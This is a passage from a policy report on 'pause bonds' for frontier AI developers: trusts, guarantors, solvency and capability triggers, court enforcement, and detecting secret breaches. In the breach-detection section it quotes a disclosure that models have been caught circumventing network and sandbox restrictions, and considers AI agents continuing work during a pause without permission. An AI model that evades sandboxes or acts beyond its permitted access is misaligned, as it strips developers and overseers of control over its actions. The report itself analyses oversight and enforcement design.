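Anthropic objects to pausing alone for reasons beyond lost sales. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. If this is right, a large bond could make the outcome worse by forcing a developer to pause alone.

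Outsiders cannot easily test the argument, and every developer can use it to justify waiting for the others. OpenAI did not make its August and September pauses conditional on what its rivals did, but those pauses were too short to show what a company would do if it were losing customers for six months.

A shared bond would answer part of the objection. Each developer's stake could take effect only once specified rivals had posted theirs, much like Anthropic's present commitments that depend on what its competitors do. In the hypothetical case, this would also cut the stake required at a 50 percent chance of forfeiture from $16 billion to $6 billion. But a single holdout could keep all the stakes from taking effect, and a foreign developer might have no reason to join.

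Competition law is another difficulty, since an agreement among rivals to stop producing something can look like a cartel. Alaga and Schuett think separate contracts with a third party might avoid this, though they stress that they are not antitrust experts. They also warn that a developer who had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up. A generous pause fund would make this more tempting, especially if other companies had paid into it.

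### Smaller developers

Large stakes favor companies that can raise money cheaply. Suppose Developer B would gain $400 million by continuing through a pause, compared with A's $8 billion. At a 50 percent chance of forfeiture, B needs a stake of $800 million and A needs $16 billion, twice the gain in each case. But if B pays 8 percent a year for its security and A pays 4 percent, the yearly cost is $64 million for B and $640 million for A, so B pays twice as much relative to its potential gain.

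In Texas, a bond requirement drove out many small oil producers, which was partly a benefit because the worst polluters were among them. A bond might not have that benefit in AI, because the companies best able to post $16 billion may also be training the most dangerous models. Limiting the requirement to developers of the most capable models, as Alaga and Schuett's plan does, would spare most small companies, but not one trying to build such a model.

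### Whether courts would enforce the stake

A court could also refuse to enforce a stake set by contract. American courts usually enforce an agreed payment for breach if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if it is a penalty meant to frighten a party into performing. A forfeitable stake is meant to frighten the developer into performing, and its size is based on the developer's gain rather than anyone else's loss.

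The holder of the stake could reply that the loss from an unsafe model might be enormous and is hard to calculate, which is when courts give the parties most freedom to agree on a figure. But if the developer kept training and nothing bad happened, it would argue that the actual loss was zero. English law may be more favorable to the holder, because since *Cavendish Square Holding v Makdessi* (2015), courts there have asked whether the payment is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the promise kept.

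The developer could also hand over the money at the start and earn back a share for each month of verified pause, so that the contract rewarded performance instead of punishing breach. A court might still treat this as a penalty, since the developer would be earning back its own money. A pause fund raises less legal difficulty because it pays for actual expenses.

Legislation would be more reliable. Congress could require the stake as a condition of training the most capable models and set the amount to be forfeited. The developer then could not rely on the contract rule against penalties, though it could still challenge the amount as excessive. A law could also impose the duty to pause directly, so that the developer could not end it by revising its own policy.

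## Who would hold, guarantee and trigger an AI pause bond

No developer has posted a pause bond, so any account of how one would work is inferred from other industries. A pause bond could borrow four parts of decommissioning assurance: an outside trustee, a guarantor, a test for when to demand security, and liability for prior owners. The trust would need the fewest changes. The test, which is based on asset value, would do harm if a regulator copied it unchanged.

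### The trust

An outside trustee suits both forms of pause bond, and would keep the pause fund and the forfeitable stake in separate accounts.

A developer's own safety body is not a substitute for an independent bond trustee with no financial stake in the developer. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as an "independent body of financially disinterested trustees" with the power to elect most of the board. But a company owned by Anthropic's founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

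The trust agreement would list what the pause fund may pay for. Holtec charged parades and softball teams to its nuclear decommissioning trusts despite such limits, and a pause fund would be harder to police because the same researcher's salary is a proper expense if she is finding out why a model failed a safety test, but not if she is designing the next model. The trustee could therefore release the money monthly, after an outside examiner had checked what the staff and computers were doing.

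The NRC makes reactor owners keep enough money to put a plant in safe storage. The equivalent for an AI pause bond would be a reserve for protecting the paused model from theft. For the hypothetical Developer A, two years of security at $50 million a month would take $1.2 billion of its $12 billion fund. The remaining $10.8 billion would cover all of A's bills for 5.4 months, compared with six months for the full fund.

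The trustee would also have to limit what the fund invests in. The NRC limits indirect holdings in nuclear companies to 10 percent, and a similar cap on AI companies would probably rule out most American index funds. AI stocks produced nearly three-quarters of the S&P 500's gains in 2026, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). Anthropic warns that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. An incident that started a pause could therefore reduce the value of a fund full of AI shares just as the developer began to need the money. Treasury bonds would earn less, but long-term growth matters little for a fund that may have to pay out next month.

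### BP's two trusts

On December 3, 2026, BP announced that it was putting $6.1 billion into an irrevocable trust for its remaining payments over the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. AskTraders' *BP Puts $6.1bn Into Trust to Cover Remaining Deepwater Horizon Bills* (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. BP funded the trust with its own cash, and the trust buys US Treasuries timed to the payments, which go to the federal government and five Gulf states. The debts stay on BP's books until it has legally settled them.

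The trust shows that a large company can set aside a sum of this size. Its $6.1 billion is about half of Developer A's $12 billion fund, and more than the $4.8 billion A would need if it stopped only training. BP created the trust within weeks of reducing its bond debt by $9.8 billion and redeeming another $3 billion of hybrid bonds, according to Trend's *bp creates $6.1B trust to settle remaining Deepwater Horizon obligations*.

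BP's trust is weaker evidence that a developer would agree to a pause bond. BP already owed the money under a court settlement, so the trust mainly changed when BP paid it. A developer would be risking money it didn't otherwise owe. Press accounts of BP's trust also don't name the trustee or explain how it will decide to release money, two of the most important terms in a pause bond.

BP's earlier fund is a closer match in size. In June 2010, less than two months after the explosion, the company met with the president and then announced an agreement to pay $20 billion into a fund for claims (BP, 2010). It would pay $5 billion that year and then $1.25 billion a quarter until it reached the total. The trustees included a former federal judge (Insurance Journal, 2010).

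While BP was still paying into the 2010 fund, it backed its promise with royalties from its oil production in the Gulf of Mexico, up to $17 billion, according to BP. This collateral depended on the business that had caused the spill. A second accident or a long ban on drilling could have reduced the royalties just when BP was least able to pay. An AI developer that pledged its own shares or future sales would create the same problem.

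Some developers have enough cash to avoid this. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed, and a $16 billion stake would be about 12 percent of that. Anthropic raised over $100 billion more in November, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). But it has promised to spend far more than it holds. Mowshowitz puts its commitments for computing capacity at roughly $800 billion, while The New Republic, citing the Wall Street Journal, gives $475 billion over the next decade, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel.

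### The guarantor

A developer short of cash could offer another company's promise instead. Offshore, a guarantor usually has nothing to gain if the operator abandons a platform. An AI guarantor might profit from the very breach it had guaranteed against, so its interest in the developer continuing matters as much as its ability to pay. These ratings are judgments based on what is known about the companies:

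| Guarantor | Ability to pay | Independence from the developer | Interest in the developer continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent company | High, if the developer has a wealthy parent | None | Very strong |
| Cloud provider | High | Low if it owns shares in the developer | Strong, unless it is also a rival |
| Investor | High for the largest | Low | Strong |
| Insurer | Low for sums this large | High | Weak |

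#### Parents and founders

Google DeepMind has a rich parent, Alphabet, but a guarantee from Alphabet would add little independence. Anthropic has no such parent. Its founders' company will hold 50.1 percent of the votes through shares in which it has no economic rights, so it could help decide whether to pause but would have little to forfeit.

Anthropic's founders held shares worth nearly $150 billion combined at the offering price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Offshore sureties often make an operator's owners sign the indemnity agreement, and a pause bond could likewise require founders to pledge shares. The people making the decision would then risk their own wealth, although their remaining shares might gain from a breach.

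#### Cloud providers and investors

A cloud provider can have a large financial interest in a developer's success, as Amazon does in Anthropic's. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). In June, Fortune (2026) estimated Amazon's stake in Anthropic at $135 billion to $160 billion.

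Suppose a cloud provider owns 15 percent of a developer worth $1 trillion, and a pause would reduce the developer's value by 5 percent. The pause would cost the provider $7.5 billion. If the provider had guaranteed a $12 billion stake, and a breach had a 50 percent chance of leading to forfeiture, its expected loss from a breach would be $6 billion, so it would still be better off if the developer broke the pause. The guarantee would have to exceed $15 billion to change that, even before counting what the provider earns from selling computing capacity.

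One big advantage of a cloud provider as guarantor is that it can turn off the computers. A large enough guarantee would give it a reason to do so.

A supplier that competes with the developer would be quicker than other suppliers to cut it off for breaking its pause. For example, Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. PitchBook (2026) calls SpaceXAI a direct competitor and noted in mid-2026 that either side could end the contract with 90 days' notice. But a competitor might also make false accusations, so it shouldn't decide whether a breach has occurred.

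Bringing in other investors may not add much independence. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought the $26 billion of shares that Anthropic sold privately alongside its public offering. These companies make money from chips or computing, so a long pause could hurt their sales as well as their investment.

#### Insurers

Insurers are more independent, but they don't sell nearly enough cover. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, told the Wall Street Journal, the newspaper's source, that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of coverage, but that it doesn't exist.

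The newsletter article *The coverage gap* reports that a broker at Aon thinks insurers could absorb a $400 million to $500 million loss from one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from a fault in a widely used model. Even $500 million is about 3% of a $16 billion stake. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

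Insurers are also limiting the AI risks they already carry. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has objected to such exclusions and will advise clients to look for cover elsewhere if an insurer imposes them.

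All this evidence concerns insurance against harm, while a pause bond would guarantee a promise to pause. A surety that took collateral might accept a larger sum, though it would find the risk of a deliberate default hard to price. An insurer might be more useful guaranteeing a few hundred million dollars in return for the right to inspect. Insurers often test AI systems before covering them, so even a small policy would add another examiner with money at risk.

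### Three triggers for three jobs

BOEM requires security when the oil left in a lease is worth less than three times the cleanup cost. Under the same rule, a developer worth $1 trillion with a $12 billion pause fund to provide would not have to post security, because its assets would be worth 83 times the cost. It would have to post security only if its value fell below $36 billion. But the developer has the most to gain from breaking a pause when its model is valuable, which is also when the rule is least likely to require security.

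A falling value does matter for a developer's ability to pay its bills. A pause bond therefore needs one trigger for solvency, another for the size of the stake, and a separate finding that starts the pause:

| Trigger | Evidence | What happens | Who certifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvency | Cash, debts and unavoidable costs | The developer replaces promises with cash | An independent auditor |
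| Value | Share price and the capability of new models | The stake rises | The trustee, using a formula, with examiners' test results |
| Capability or incident | A failed safety test or a serious incident | The pause begins | Outside examiners, subject to review by a court |

#### Solvency and value

Credit ratings alone would make a poor solvency trigger. Anthropic's chief executive said in November 2026 that the company was "hoping to be investment grade", which suggests it wasn't yet. BOEM's 2024 rating test would therefore treat it as financially weak despite its very large cash balance. A better test would compare a developer's cash with the bills due over the next year, including payments under contracts it cannot cancel.

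A stock market listing makes the value trigger easier to calculate, but not simple. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $97.17, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). At the closing price, the company was worth about $1.3 trillion based on existing shares, or $1.8 trillion including shares it might have to issue. If a breach would raise the company's value by 5 percent and carry a 50 percent chance of forfeiture, the stake would have to exceed $130 billion using the lower valuation or $180 billion using the higher one.

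The bond's terms would need to specify which measure applies and require averaging it over several months. They should also stop the stake from falling during a pause. Otherwise, if investors disliked the pause and sold their shares, the developer would have less to lose by ending the pause.

The share price also reflects only what investors know. A developer may have an unreleased model far better than anything on sale, and could have to pause that model. Examiners would therefore need the power to raise the stake by a preset amount if such a model passed certain tests. They should do so before the pause, because a developer already tempted to break its promise may refuse to add money.

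#### The finding that starts a pause

Most developers' safety policies are too vague to serve as the condition in a bond. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Many companies wrote only that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, and didn't make clear who would decide. Several measured their risks against those of competitors, so a company could use a competitor's carelessness to justify its own.

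California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own published policy, but Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation is still unclear. A pause bond would need a more precise trigger, such as a score on a specified test or an agent's unauthorized access to outside computers, and would have to specify who decides whether it has been met.

AI Frontiers' proposal for catastrophe bonds compares two triggers for a payout. Waiting for a court decision would be accurate but slow, while relying on a measurable event would be fast but might not identify a real catastrophe. The proposal suggests combining them by putting the money in escrow when someone detects a technical failure and paying it out only after a court confirms liability. A pause bond could work similarly. The pause would begin as soon as examiners reported a failed test, but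 the developer would lose its stake only after a court found that it had not paused.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* offers a possible timetable for this. It proposes letting senior federal officials halt dangerous AI work immediately. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A mistaken 72-hour halt to everything would cost Developer A about $200 million in unavoidable bills, much less than it might gain by hiding a real problem.

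The choice of examiner is just as important, because a company that the developer hires and pays has a reason to keep its client happy. ARI would start with government examiners and add accredited private ones only when enough good ones existed. Eventually, the developer would choose one examiner for each type of risk and the government would assign another, while continuing to do some examinations itself. If a pause bond required two examiners to agree before the developer could resume, the developer would find it harder to end a pause by choosing a lenient one.

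### Detecting a secret breach

It is easy to confirm that an oil platform has been removed, but an AI developer could continue training in a data center that nobody outside the company was watching. Cloud providers could report unusual use of their computers, though this wouldn't help if the developer owned its data centers or rented others through a subsidiary. Examiners could compare electricity use, computer logs and staff assignments with the terms of the pause. Employees might report work that leaves no obvious trace, and ARI would protect whistleblowers by law.

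Using several of these methods would allow a smaller stake. Suppose Developer A would gain $8 billion from a breach, and that a court would order forfeiture whenever anyone detected one. If cloud records had a 30 percent chance of revealing the breach and were the only check, the stake would have to exceed $26.7 billion. If examiners and employees each had a separate 30 percent chance, the combined chance would be

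1 − 0.7³ = 66 percent

and the necessary stake would fall to about $12.2 billion. In practice, the chances would not be fully separate, because a developer careful enough to deceive its cloud provider would probably try to deceive its examiners too.

An AI system might also break the pause without the developer's permission. Bloomberg Law quotes Anthropic's disclosure that models have been caught "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions". If the developer lost its whole stake whenever this happened, even a careful developer might forfeit, and the bond would deter deliberate breaches less well. But if unauthorized activity never counted, a developer could blame its AI agents for work it wanted done. A fairer rule might require the developer to report and stop such activity within hours, and to forfeit its stake if it concealed the activity or let it continue.

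### Buyers, breakaway teams and copied models

Regulators can trace who owned an offshore platform through the lease records. Something similar could work when a company buys an AI developer. The buyer would have to provide a replacement bond before receiving the model, and the seller's bond would stay in place until then. The seller would therefore also have a reason to check whether the buyer can afford the bond.

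The duty would need to attach to the model as well as the company. Otherwise a buyer could buy the computers and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), hire the staff, and leave the bond with an empty company. American law normally lets a buyer take a company's assets without its debts, with exceptions for fraud and for a buyer that merely continues the old business.

Further training by the buyer would also complicate the seller's liability, because it could be hard to tell whose work caused the danger. This is less of a problem with oil, where a well the buyer drills is separate from the seller's wells. A reasonable rule would hold the seller responsible for selling to a buyer without a bond, but not for everything the buyer did later.

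Breakaway teams are different because they may leave with expertise but no model. WGCU reports that former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 over concerns about safety and quickly raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Making OpenAI liable for Anthropic's models would be unfair, since OpenAI doesn't control them. That liability would also give OpenAI a reason to keep staff from leaving, even when they had good safety reasons to go.

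The new company should instead need its own bond once it reaches a certain size. ARI's thresholds for federal oversight could define that size. They cover a developer that has started training a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A breakaway team with rich investors might reach that level quickly, so the bond should be due before its first large training run.

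Copied weights are the hardest case for a pause bond. Anthropic warns that foreign states or its own employees could steal its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A thief has posted no bond, and the developer cannot make the thief pause. A developer also cannot recall a model it has published for download. Preventing copying matters more than deciding who is liable for it, though developers might protect their models better if they could forfeit the bond for carelessness.

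### One design in three cases

Suppose Developer A has a bond with the following terms. The amounts are hypothetical:

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Pause fund | $12 billion in Treasuries, which the trustee releases monthly for listed costs |
| Stake | $25 billion in a separate trust, also in Treasuries |
| Guarantee | A cloud provider promises up to $10 billion more if the value trigger raises the stake, and can recover any payment from A |
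| Start of the pause | A finding by either of two outside examiners |
| End of the pause | Agreement by both examiners that A's model meets the safety condition |
| Forfeiture | A court confirms that A broke the pause |
| Sale of the model | The buyer must replace the bond first |

With a 50 percent chance of forfeiture, the $25 billion stake would deter A from a breach worth up to $12.5 billion.

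#### The developer nears insolvency

Suppose A is four months into a pause. It owes $60 billion and has $40 billion in assets besides its stake. The pause fund is paying its bills, so A has no immediate need to restart. If it keeps its promise and gets the stake back, its shareholders will have $5 billion left after A pays its debts.

Now suppose restarting would add $8 billion to A's assets. If A restarts and keeps its stake, the shareholders will have $13 billion. If A forfeits the stake, they will have nothing, because A will have only $48 billion to pay $60 billion in debts. At a 50 percent chance of each, restarting is worth an average of $6.5 billion to the shareholders, compared with $5 billion for continuing the pause. The $25 billion stake no longer deters them, because A's lenders would bear most of the loss.

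This is Shavell's judgment-proof problem again. Posting a larger stake at this point wouldn't solve it, even if A could find the money. The solvency trigger would have to bring in stronger controls while A was still solvent, such as a cloud provider's power to cut off A's computers without A's consent. Lenders could also help, because in this example they would lose $12 billion if A forfeited its stake. They would therefore have good reason to demand inspection rights and make breaking the pause a default on their loans.

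If A went bankrupt anyway, its creditors would probably want to sell the model to the highest bidder. A bankruptcy court might also let A reject its contract to pause, leaving only a claim for damages against the estate. A federal law requiring the pause would be harder to escape, and it could require any buyer to take over the pause and the bond. The trustee should keep the reserve that pays for security, since a bankrupt developer might stop paying the people who guard the model.

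#### A rival takes the lead

In the next case, A is solvent, but a rival releases a much better model. A now expects to gain $16 billion by restarting, up from $8 billion. At a 50 percent chance of forfeiture, the stake has to exceed $32 billion to deter A, so the original $25 billion is no longer enough.

The guarantee would raise the total to $35 billion and restore the deterrent, if the value trigger responded in time. But the rival's release might lower A's share price even as it made A more eager to restart, so an important rival release would also have to trigger an increase in the stake. The cloud provider would need to have promised the extra money beforehand, because after the release it might want A to restart too.

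If A's gain rose to $20 billion, even a $35 billion bond would fail at a 50 percent chance of forfeiture. If better inspections raised that chance to 80 percent, the same bond would work, because A would need to gain more than $28 billion to come out ahead.

A would also argue that pausing alone makes the world less safe. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the industry does too. If the rival had posted a similar bond and its model met the same condition, the examiners could make the rival pause too. If the rival had posted no such bond, A's bond would need a rule for that case.

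If A were automatically released when a rival moved ahead, its promise would be useless in a race. A narrower exception would let A do specified safety research or defensive work under supervision while its other development stayed paused. Ending the whole pause should require both examiners to find that continuing it would increase the danger, not merely that A was losing customers. That would be difficult to judge, and a mistake either way could have serious consequences.

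#### The government wants to waive the bond

Offshore regulators have repeatedly loosened their requirements, and a government might do the same for AI to help its developers compete or to speed up military work. An irrevocable trust would stop A from taking its money back on its own, but it would give less protection if the government were the only beneficiary and agreed to release A.

BP's settlement shows how a beneficiary can change what a company owes. In October 2026, Louisiana accepted about $350 million immediately instead of $373 million over seven years. The state may have done well, because it got the money sooner and avoided the risk of waiting. But the public would be less safe if A delivered even slightly less than a full pause. If the government released the stake halfway through, A would lose its financial reason to continue the pause.

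A second beneficiary would make a waiver harder. A state government or an independent public body could have the right to enforce the bond and refuse its early release, much as a dual-obligee bond protects both the government and a former owner. The contract could also require a public hearing and a court's approval. Letting rival developers veto the release would be riskier, because they could profit from keeping A paused and the arrangement might violate competition law.

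The government could weaken the bond without formally waiving it, by underfunding the examiners, refusing to act on their findings or never appointing them. BOEM similarly never fully enforced its 2024 rule. The second beneficiary should be able to choose a replacement examiner and ask a court to start the pause. The trust could pay for both, so enforcement would not depend on the next federal budget.

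Congress could still override most of these protections by changing the law. If it ordered A to resume, A should not forfeit its stake for obeying. But the trustee could keep the money until the original term ended, so that it could secure the pause again if a court struck down the order or a later government reversed it.
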